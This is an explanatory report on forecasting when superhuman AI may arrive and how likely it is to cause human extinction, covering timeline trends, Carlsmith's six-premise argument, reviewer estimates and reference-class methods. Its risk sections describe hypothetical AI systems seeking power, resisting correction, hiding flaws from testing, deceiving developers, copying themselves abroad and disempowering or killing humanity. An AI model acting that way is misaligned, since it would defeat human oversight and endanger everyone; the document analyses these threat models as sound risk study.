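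Lifland and colleagues' biggest piece of evidence was a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current extra speed. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. They then extended several trends, including how far AI boosts researchers' output and what share of Anthropic's research tasks it can automate. Most of these simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also used their existing computer model, which simulates many possible futures, keeping only the runs in which AI had sped up progress 1.7 times in November 2026. In the median of these runs, the superhuman researcher arrived in February 2027.

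This calls for caution because, less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given a speed-up that large by November a chance of less than 4%. A model that gave such a low chance to what then happened may well be wrong, and discarding the runs that don't fit won't fix it. The modelers looked for the mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

The METR estimate is also uncertain. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on assumptions about how hard the test questions were. A figure of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't easily check which figure is right.

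The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved back and forth. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, though their medians were later. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AI that replaces human programmers was late 2029 by early 2026 and mid-2028 by April. Shifts of a year or two have very little effect on a forecast for 2076, although they matter a lot to anyone planning for 2027.

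The far end of the group's intervals is more useful for a forecast to 2076. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for when artificial superintelligence would arrive was 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's was 2028 to 2165. Two of the best-known advocates of short timelines therefore each gave a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence would take more than 130 years. The November evidence is a strong reason to move the near end of those intervals, but a weaker reason to move the far end, which covers futures in which something blocks progress for a very long time.

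### The case for a slow arrival

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the most detailed current case against the trend forecasts. It compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI agents doing real research inside the companies. Extrapolating from benchmark scores implies that the best AI in September should have had an 80% success rate on tasks of 26.7 hours. For real tasks, Naam's central estimate for OpenAI is about 12 minutes and his estimate for Google is about 9 minutes, so the extrapolated length is 133 and 177 times as long. Comparing each company's figure with the benchmark estimate for the same model narrows the ratios to 33 and 41.

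If real work lags behind the benchmarks by a constant factor of 133, or about seven doublings, the delay is two years at the current doubling rate and four at the older one. The lag looks smaller at a lower success rate. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that without help, OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours, which would put real work about a year behind. Naam considers the objection that some real tasks may be impossible, and that no agent could reach 80% on a list with enough of them.

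Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, forecasts that extend the benchmark trend will be wrong, and adding a fixed number of years to them won't correct the error. But four months of data from one company is too little to establish a growth rate that will hold for decades.

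The uneven results suggest where AI is weak. OpenAI's agents did well at checking on training runs but failed about three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models efficiently. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, the models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made AI good at coding and mathematics partly by letting it practice on problems whose answers a computer can check. This kind of practice is much harder to set up when success is vague or takes years to show, as with choosing a research direction.

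Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. According to Epoch AI, people like him and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about what benchmarks mean. A person can expect AI to pass every test on schedule and still think that passing them has little bearing on whether AI can replace human workers.

Most of this disagreement is about when in the fifty-year window superhuman AI will arrive. Even an arrival twenty or thirty years from now, which counts as very late in today's debate, would come in 2046 or 2056, decades before the window ends in 2076.

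### How the forecasts have done so far

Epoch AI reviewed the 421 volunteers' predictions for the end of 2025. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems (40% against an actual 40.7%), and on a set of open-ended machine-learning problems. It was too high on a well-known programming benchmark (88% against 81%) and too low on cybersecurity competition tasks (62% against 82%). It was furthest off on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was $30.4 billion rather than the predicted $16 billion. This is some evidence against the view that AI does well on tests and little else, because customers were spending more on it than even these enthusiasts expected.

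The people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well on one-year forecasts as those who expected it later, so these forecasts can't be used to tell who is right about the longer run.

The expert panel underestimated how quickly time horizons would grow. When its survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

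Some forecasts have overestimated progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure later revised to 75%. But an early-2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow from about ten times a year in 2026 or 2027, and it had not slowed by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months. Outside the AI Futures Project, most of the big errors have been underestimates, which is a reason to shift survey dates somewhat earlier. None of these forecasts tests anyone's ability to predict fifty years ahead.

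### What could keep it out of the window

Superhuman AI might need an ability that current methods can't produce, and the obvious candidate is judgment about what to work on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that people still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue, though the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If AI systems remain poor at such judgment, they could become extraordinary tools without ever outperforming the best scientists. But this would prevent superhuman AI within fifty years only if a large, well-funded field failed to close the gap in all that time. The field is only seventy years old, and for most of its history it was tiny.

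Money and computing power could also run short. Spending on AI can't grow faster than the economy indefinitely, and Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow. The trend table allows a rough estimate of how severe a slowdown would have to be to delay career-length tasks until 2076. Reaching them takes 11.5 more doublings, so the average doubling time would have to rise to more than four years, about fourteen times the current figure. With seven more doublings added for Naam's gap between benchmarks and real work, it would have to rise to about 2.7 years. A slowdown like that could happen if investors stopped funding AI and algorithms stopped improving, but a fall in AI stocks or a few years of weak funding would not be enough.

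The third possibility is that people deliberately stop developing AI. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, but their forecasts assume that neither happens. A halt from 2027 to 2045 would still leave three decades for superhuman AI to arrive. To prevent it throughout the fifty years, a ban would have to hold in every capable country for about half a century, while better algorithms and cheaper chips made the ban easier to break. A world war or another disaster that destroyed the chip industry could have the same effect.

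### A range for 2076

The evidence supports a probability of roughly 60% to 90% that superhuman AI will arrive by 2076. The lower end is based on the expert panel's answers, which put AGI at about 66% by that date, reduced by a few points because superhuman AI is harder to achieve. For the upper end, someone who finds the recent trends convincing might give a 95% chance of arrival if nothing stops development and a 5–10% chance that a lasting ban or a disaster stops it, for an overall probability of about 86% to 90%.

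A probability below 50% can be defended, since Davidson's method gives about 15% and the occupation question gives about 30%. But Davidson's method leaves out what AI can do now, and researchers answered the occupation question in 2023. Someone who gives less than 50% today should be able to name an obstacle that is more likely than not to last fifty years.

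## Estimating extinction risk by breaking the path into steps

Trends can help date the arrival of superhuman AI, but they say little about whether it would kill everyone, because no such system has existed yet. One way to estimate the conditional extinction probability is to list the steps that would lead to extinction, estimate the probability of each, and multiply:

$$P(A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1) \cdots P(A_n \mid A_1 \cap \dots \cap A_{n-1})$$

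An estimate can be far off if it ignores that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose a basement floods only if a severe storm hits and the pump fails. The pump fails on 5% of ordinary days, but in half of severe storms, because storms cut the electricity. If a severe storm has a 10% chance of coming this year, the risk of a flood is 10% × 50% = 5%. Using the pump's failure rate on ordinary days would give 0.5%, which is ten times too low.

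### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". An APS system need not excel at nearly everything, as a superhuman AI would, but a superhuman AI that never made plans would not be an APS system.

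Power is useful for almost any goal, so a system with a badly chosen goal could have a reason to acquire money and computing power and to stop people from correcting it, even if it isn't hostile to them. Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe into six premises.

| Premise, with a deadline of 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
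| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

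Carlsmith is unsure of the second premise because specialized systems that don't plan might do most of the work people want done. On the third, he thinks it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but that developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it will meet. He also expects testing to expose many problems before deployment, unless systems hide them. If the third premise is true, he expects less careful developers to risk deployment and pressure the others to follow. The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. That is far short of the end of human control, so he gives the fifth premise only 40%.

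He would add a percentage point or two to the total for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. His low-end and high-end values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new values for the premises.

### The estimate if such systems arrive

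The first premise is about arrival. Without it, the other five multiply to

$$0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 7.9\%$$

which is the chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems become feasible by then. If Carlsmith's 2022 increase came entirely from the later premises, the conditional figure is now above 15%. If it came partly from expecting APS systems sooner, the figure is lower. The second premise also looks safer than it did in 2021, since AI companies now use agents that plan and carry out research tasks. Setting it to 100% raises the original 7.9% to 9.9%.

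Carlsmith also wrote a version with only three premises. He gave 65% to arrival, 35% to the alignment problem being hard in the sense of the longer version's third premise, and 20% to the resulting systems causing an existential catastrophe. The last two multiply to 7%, close to the longer version's 7.9%. This agreement is weak evidence for either number, because he chose the two sets of probabilities to be consistent.

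### Where the reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy published twelve people's reviews of the report, and most of the reviewers gave their own probability for each premise. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment also collected answers from 21 superforecasters. The table leaves out the second and sixth premises to save space. The last column is each overall estimate divided by that person's probability of arrival.

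| Reviewer | Arrival | Alignment is hard | $1 trillion of damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe by 2070 | Catastrophe given arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 65% | 84% |
| Lifland | 65% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 30% | 46% |
| Wallace | 10% | 30% | 95% | 75% | 2% | 20% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 12% | 16% |
| Nanda | 65% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 9% | 14% |
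| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5% | 8% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 3.5% | 6% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 2% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |

The table omits two of the twelve reviewers because their answers don't fit its columns. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, put the probability of catastrophe at more than 77%, or about 90% given arrival. A second anonymous reviewer put it below 0.001%. The median of the twelve is about 10% given arrival, but Open Philanthropy chose these reviewers, and another dozen could easily have had a very different median.

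Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the overall risk at 2%. Wallace thinks APS systems probably won't arrive by 2070 but would be quite dangerous if they did, while the engineer is almost sure they will arrive and expects people to catch the problem in time. Someone who becomes convinced that superhuman AI is coming soon should therefore be much more worried if they share Wallace's view of the later steps than if they share the engineer's.

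Most of the remaining disagreement is about whether alignment is hard and whether a serious failure would end in disempowerment. Kokotajlo's answers to premises two to six multiply to 42 times Garfinkel's. The alignment premise accounts for a factor of 5, the disempowerment premise for 3.2, the premise about a trillion dollars of damage for 1.8, and the other two together for 1.5. Garfinkel thinks developers may find it easy to select for systems that don't seek power. Kokotajlo expects alignment to be difficult and sees many ways the world could fail to get a useful warning. Thorstad's estimate is tiny mainly because of his answers on alignment and disempowerment. With Carlsmith's values for those two, his probability of catastrophe given arrival would be about 1%.

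In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares and Carlsmith disagree about whether smaller AI disasters would serve as warnings. Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so the first disaster of that size might well kill everyone. He also doubts that people would learn from a smaller one. He says COVID was a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and he expected it would not end research worldwide that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the COVID example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people, he thinks governments might ban the research and even threaten to bomb each other's computing centers. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough, but thinks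 it is unlikely because the AI's abilities would have to be so precisely limited.

### From disempowerment to extinction

Carlsmith's six premises could all be true without anyone dying. He notes that an AI system could gain much of its power peacefully, by selling people things they want. To estimate extinction risk, a forecaster can replace the sixth premise, which is a judgment about value, with the probability that everyone dies given that humanity has been disempowered. Carlsmith's probabilities for the second to fifth premises multiply to 8.3%, which is an upper limit on the probability of extinction by this route because extinction would itself disempower humanity.

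How far the probability of extinction falls below this upper bound is mostly guesswork. By Paul Christiano's estimates, about half of AI takeovers would kill most people within ten years, though not necessarily everyone. Carlsmith's numbers would give a conditional extinction probability of 4.2% if half of disempowerments ended in extinction before the deadline, and 0.8% if one in ten did.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines this step by tracing how a harmful process involving AI could spread and what would have to fail for it to become permanent. A disaster can begin in one sector and grow because others depend on it, as when a communications failure delays the repair of the power supply that communications need. But global disruption need not lead to the collapse of civilization, and collapse need not lead to extinction. People live all over the world,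 some depend little on modern infrastructure, and humans can survive without modern institutions. Even if the survivors could no longer reproduce, humanity would not be extinct until they had all died. An argument that AI would cause extinction must explain why every group of survivors would eventually die out and why nothing would prevent it.

For any permanent disaster, Sienicki and Sienicki add the chance of reaching it through a catastrophe to the chance of reaching it without one. People could lose control gradually, for example, without any disaster. Extinction is simpler, because it always includes a global catastrophe in its last five years. So the formula reduces to

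$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{catastrophe}) \times (1 - Q)$$

where Q is the probability that some people survive the catastrophe and its aftermath. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, but with a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and a Q of 95%, the risk of extinction would be 0.5%.

They also warn that the chance of extinction given a catastrophe can rise while the world gets safer. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 futures contain a catastrophe, and 10 of those end in extinction. A new safeguard then prevents 80 of the survivable catastrophes and 2 of the fatal ones. That leaves 18 catastrophes, 8 of them fatal, so the chance of extinction given a catastrophe rises from 10% to 44%, even though the overall risk of extinction falls from 1% to 0.8%.

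A team at the RAND Corporation studied whether an AI that set out to kill everyone could succeed. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by studying nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Vermeer, who led the team, concluded in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. Even if all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear weapons exploded, some people would probably survive. The team considered pandemics a more plausible threat, but a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. An AI would also need to keep operating after society had collapsed, which it couldn't do now because the infrastructure it runs on depends on people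 (The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

This is good evidence that one large shock would probably leave survivors, but much weaker evidence about an intelligent adversary that keeps trying to kill them. Carlsmith contrasts such an AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. If each attempt to find and kill the survivors of a catastrophe had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that anyone was still alive would be 95% after one attempt and about 60% after ten. This calculation assumes that the AI still has electricity, working machines and a way to repair them after the first attempt. A superhuman AI that arrives before robots can do most physical work might destroy its own means of survival along with ours.

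The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these risks, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then kill everyone by any method, over any length of time. The Observatory also objects that RAND considered only three threats, when a superintelligence might think of others. A commenter replied that the obvious way to rebut RAND would be to describe a method that works.

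The Observatory is right that an AI could overpower everyone without killing them. But in its Dutch example, most of the population outlived the occupation, which shows that conquest need not mean extinction. An AI already in control would need a further reason to kill everyone. Carlsmith suggests that humans might threaten its plans or compete with it for resources, or that it might be indifferent to whether they have food, water and a livable climate. The threat to its plans gets weaker once people have lost all their power, but the other two reasons don't. In the comments, the Observatory's side says that an AI in control could have billions of years to act. That is a reason to think extinction is more likely eventually, but not necessarily by 2076, when the forecast ends.

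### Why long chains give low answers

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky uses this forecast as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. A candidate who passes four stages he was expected to fail is probably stronger than people thought, so his chances in the last two should be higher too.

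Yudkowsky describes three mistakes that people make with such chains. They don't raise the later probabilities enough after assuming that the earlier steps happened, they leave out other routes to the same result, and they prefer moderate probabilities to extreme ones. The third mistake alone can change the answer more than fourfold. Raising the probability of each of six steps from 70% to 90% raises their product from 12% to 53%, and few people can say which of those probabilities a step such as "the damage grows until humans lose control" deserves.

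The first mistake can be just as large. Suppose half of all possible futures are careless worlds, in which each of six steps has a 90% chance, and the other half are careful worlds, in which each has a 50% chance. Every step has a 70% chance on average. Multiplying six of those gives 12%, but the right answer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9)^6 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5)^6 \approx 27\%$$

Once five steps have happened, the world is almost certainly one of the careless ones, so the sixth should get 88% instead of 70%.

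Soares thinks Carlsmith's 5% is largely a product of this method. If you try to look reasonably uncertain by giving each step about 50%, you get 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three, and 5% lies between the two. Soares's own estimates were 69% with six steps and 77% with three.

The other reviews show the same pattern. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' six multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Part of that gap may come from multiplying medians. In a separate question, Good Judgment asked them how likely out-of-control AGI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070, and they said 6%. The later deadline makes the 6% hard to compare with the 1% in the table, but it seems unlikely to explain all of the difference.

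Carlsmith accepts that these biases exist, but argues that some outcomes do need many things to go wrong. Multiplying is the right way to estimate the chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He also thinks some of his premises are largely unrelated, since the difficulty of alignment doesn't depend on when APS systems arrive. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chance that cryonics will work was Yudkowsky's most scathing example of the fallacy, replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones and left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. A commenter on Kaufman's reply recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, routinely used the method. So the method can work, but the later probabilities need much more care than they usually get.

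### Other routes to catastrophe

Carlsmith's chain covers only AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes. Scribner reports that experts worry about two broad paths, people losing control of powerful AI and people using it as a weapon, and the chain leaves out the second. Including other paths can raise the estimate. In his review, Lifland gave a 30% chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI and about a 35–40% chance of existential catastrophe from AI of any kind.

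If loss of control has an 8% chance and misuse has a 5% chance in the futures where control holds, the total risk is 8% + 92% × 5% = 12.6%. But reducing one risk can increase another. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting advanced AI to governments and trusted companies makes some disasters less likely but increases the danger that a few people take too much power. A forecaster who lowers the probability of those disasters because of such a policy should therefore raise the probability of a power grab.

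Soares, posting as So8res (2022), goes further in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He thinks most possible futures with AGI end in ruin, and that survival, rather than ruin, requires a long list of things to go right. He puts the probability of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He recognizes that a list of requirements for survival can mislead in the same way as a list of requirements for disaster. The requirements are correlated, because a world competent enough to meet one would probably meet others. So however many he lists, his probability of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be.

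### Why detailed stories can give high answers

Presenting a path as a series of steps can also make it seem too likely. People often judge a detailed story more probable than a simple event it contains, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. "An AI system deceives its developers, copies itself abroad and takes over a power grid" can't be more likely than "an AI system takes over a power grid", but it may feel more likely because each event explains the next. A forecaster who estimates the probability of the whole story at once may therefore overestimate it. Estimating each step separately is one remedy, and Carlsmith warns that a shorter argument can hide how many assumptions it depends on. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* warns instead that people who know about the conjunction fallacy may be too easily persuaded by a long chain of steps and the low probability it produces.

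Carlsmith has two further doubts about his own argument. First, it describes a very specific future, and he suspects that such visions are usually wrong, often for reasons that nobody discussed. Second, most of the people he talks to about AI risk are already worried about it, so they are more likely to notice if the argument omits a route to disaster than if it omits a reason for safety.

It is useful to write a chain for survival as well as one for catastrophe. Soares gives an example in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, survival has a 22.5% chance. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three, just as Soares objects that catastrophe might not require all of Carlsmith's premises.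 Someone who accepts both chains gives 5% to catastrophe and 22.5% to survival, which leaves 72.5% unaccounted for.

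## Estimating extinction risk from comparable past cases

Another way to estimate the conditional extinction probability is to find past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI and count how often they ended in extinction. Forecasters call such a set of events a reference class. They call a forecast based on a reference class an "outside view", because it sets aside the details of the case at hand.

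The outside view, which forecasts from similar past cases, can be more accurate than careful planning. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before it. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it 1 day before the deadline, so repeating that answer would have given a better forecast than thinking about the essay.

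No technology has ever wiped out humanity, and according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), there are not even close analogies. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor place forecasts on a spectrum by how reliable a guide past cases are. Past coin tosses are a highly reliable guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which other drivers it uses for comparison. Political events are harder to forecast. In 2015, no country had left the euro, so forecasters estimating whether Greece would leave could have looked at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. They think extinction from AI is far less like anything in the past than even these political events, and that no reference class fits it.

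### Freitas-Groff's classes

Freitas-Groff tried several reference classes anyway in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), which won a second prize in Open Philanthropy's contest on AI risk. The table shows what each class implies for the first fifty years of superhuman AI. He averaged many estimates within each class in two ways, one of which, the geometric mean, is more sensitive to very low values.

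| Class | What he counts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that die out | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known extinction threats | Chance that one of them, such as an asteroid or an engineered disease, kills everyone | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| Threatening inventions | Extinctions caused by past inventions (none) | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Current AI systems | Deaths in recorded incidents, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
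| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.29% | 0.0645% |

(A geometric mean can't normally exceed the arithmetic mean. It does for current AI systems because he replaced the zeros before calculating it.)

Freitas-Groff's overall range for extinction by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and his averages across the classes run from about 0.03% to 4%. Although he gives the date as 2070, the estimates behind these averages cover the fifty years after superhuman AI arrives, so they are probabilities of extinction conditional on its arrival.

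Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the species class, which starts from what happened when humans spread around the world. About half of megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out soon after humans arrived, as did two thirds of megafauna genera, the broader groups to which species belong. But humans may be unusual, since as far as he knows, no other great ape has driven another species to extinction. So he also divides the 50% figure by the number of great ape species (eight), which gives 6.25%, and by the number of primate species (450), which gives 0.11%. He also includes invasive mammals. Each predator that people introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while each herbivore had no effect.

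The result depends heavily on whether one divides. Freitas-Groff supports dividing by quoting Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. But humans may be the exception because they are the most intelligent species, and a superhuman AI would be more intelligent still. On that view, the figure should be much closer to 50%.

Humans also differ from mammoths. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists a wide habitat, a large population and a varied diet as traits that protect a species, and humans have all of them. Animals also died out from hunting, disease and loss of habitat, and an AI might not kill people in those ways. Freitas-Groff replies that all three are examples of a species using its surroundings without regard for its neighbors, as an AI might.

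Humans wiped out 62–80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they appeared suddenly, but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where they had evolved or lived for much longer. If the same pattern holds for AI, a sudden jump in its ability would be more dangerous than a gradual rise.

The class of known threats gives a far lower figure. It includes exploding stars, nuclear war, biological attacks and asteroids, whose frequency astronomers can estimate. Freitas-Groff uses this class because people argue that superhuman AI, like these threats, could cause extinction, so the risk from them is a natural place to start. The highest estimate in the class is about 1 in 90,000 a year, or 0.056% over fifty years, and comes from extending the pattern of past bioterrorism to an attack that kills everyone.

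The size of some of these "known" risks is very uncertain. One of Freitas-Groff's sources puts the yearly chance that nuclear war ends or permanently ruins civilization at 1 in 2 million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If he was right, and only one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than 600 times as high. Freitas-Groff expects the reference class to underestimate the risk from AI, because killing every human by accident is difficult and an AI could try to do it deliberately.

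The last two classes in the table are weak evidence. For current AI systems, Freitas-Groff took deaths from a database of AI incidents, fitted several statistical curves to them, and extended the curves to 8 billion deaths. He found at most a few dozen incidents in which AI had killed people. Most of the curves give an annual extinction risk of zero, one gives about 1 in 10,000, and none passes a test of how well it fits the data. He calls the estimates "very tenuous". They also don't account for future AI systems being more powerful than those already in use.

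For consumer products, his numbers range from a 1 in 5 billion chance of dying from recalled meat to the 58.5% of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years. Another is the 1.35% of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons. The average of 2.29% mixes deaths with defects that harmed nobody, so it doesn't estimate the probability of any single outcome.

### No extinctions in n inventions

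For the inventions class, Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked those that might have seemed capable of ending humanity. None of them did, but surviving a few dangerous inventions doesn't prove that the next one is safe. To get an extinction risk above the simple frequency of zero, he started with a prior, which is a spread of belief over the possible extinction rates before counting any cases.

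He used a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has an average of a/(a + b), and each invention that humanity survives adds 1 to b. (An extinction would add 1 to a.) He started from Beta(0.5, 0.5), so after n inventions and no extinctions the distribution is Beta(0.5, n + 0.5), and the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is

$$P = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + n + 0.5} = \frac{0.5}{n+1}$$

Freitas-Groff counted comparable past cases in three ways. Grouping similar inventions gives about 9 cases and an estimated extinction risk of 5%. Counting each invention separately gives about 81 cases and 0.6%. For the third count, he looked at what share of today's emerging technologies people plausibly describe as extinction risks, and assumed that a similar share of past technologies would have looked as threatening. That gives about 7 cases and 6.3%.

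The next table compares his prior with two others. Beta(1, 1) treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, as Laplace's rule does, and Beta(0.01, 0.99) starts from a 1% chance of extinction.

| Inventions survived | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(0.01, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 7 | 6.3% | 11% | 0.13% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 9.1% | 0.10% |
| 81 | 0.61% | 1.2% | 0.012% |
| 500 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.002% |

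A longer list of survived inventions lowers every estimate but doesn't change the ratio between the first and last columns. The estimate from Beta(0.5, 0.5) is always fifty times the estimate from Beta(0.01, 0.99), because the numerator comes entirely from the prior. The ratio would change only if an extinction occurred.

Beta(0.5, 0.5) is also a strange prior for inventions. It is a standard choice for assuming very little, but it gives a 20% chance that more than nine in ten threatening inventions would wipe out humanity. Freitas-Groff thinks the result should perhaps be an upper bound, because it ignores everything else people know, including how long humans have survived.

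Even without a prior, we can learn something from the inventions by asking which extinction rates would make survival very unlikely. If each of 9 inventions had a 40% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.6⁹, or about 1%. With 81 inventions, a 5.5% chance for each would make survival about as unlikely. So the record is good evidence against very high rates, provided AI belongs on the list, but we can't use it to distinguish a 1% risk from a risk of one in a million.

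### How long species last

The natural lifespan of mammal species gives one of the lowest estimates. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies an extinction risk of about 0.005% over fifty years. The human record is consistent with a rate that low. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million with a constant yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, and one in ten with a risk of 1 in 87,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year (0.36% over fifty years) and probably below 1 in 87,000 per year (0.06% over fifty years).

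Humanity's survival of old dangers is weak evidence about a new one. Someone who has driven safely for thirty years can't use that record to estimate the risk of a first parachute jump. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. Past rates may understate the risk even from natural hazards. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a warning that the estimate ignores how such hazards could interact with the weaknesses of modern civilization. The mammal rate describes a world without superhuman AI, so using it as the probability of extinction if such AI arrives would assume that the arrival doesn't change the risk.

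Survivorship bias is also a problem. Any species that looks back on its history will find that it has survived every danger so far, so our long record of survival might reflect luck without which we would not be here to examine it.

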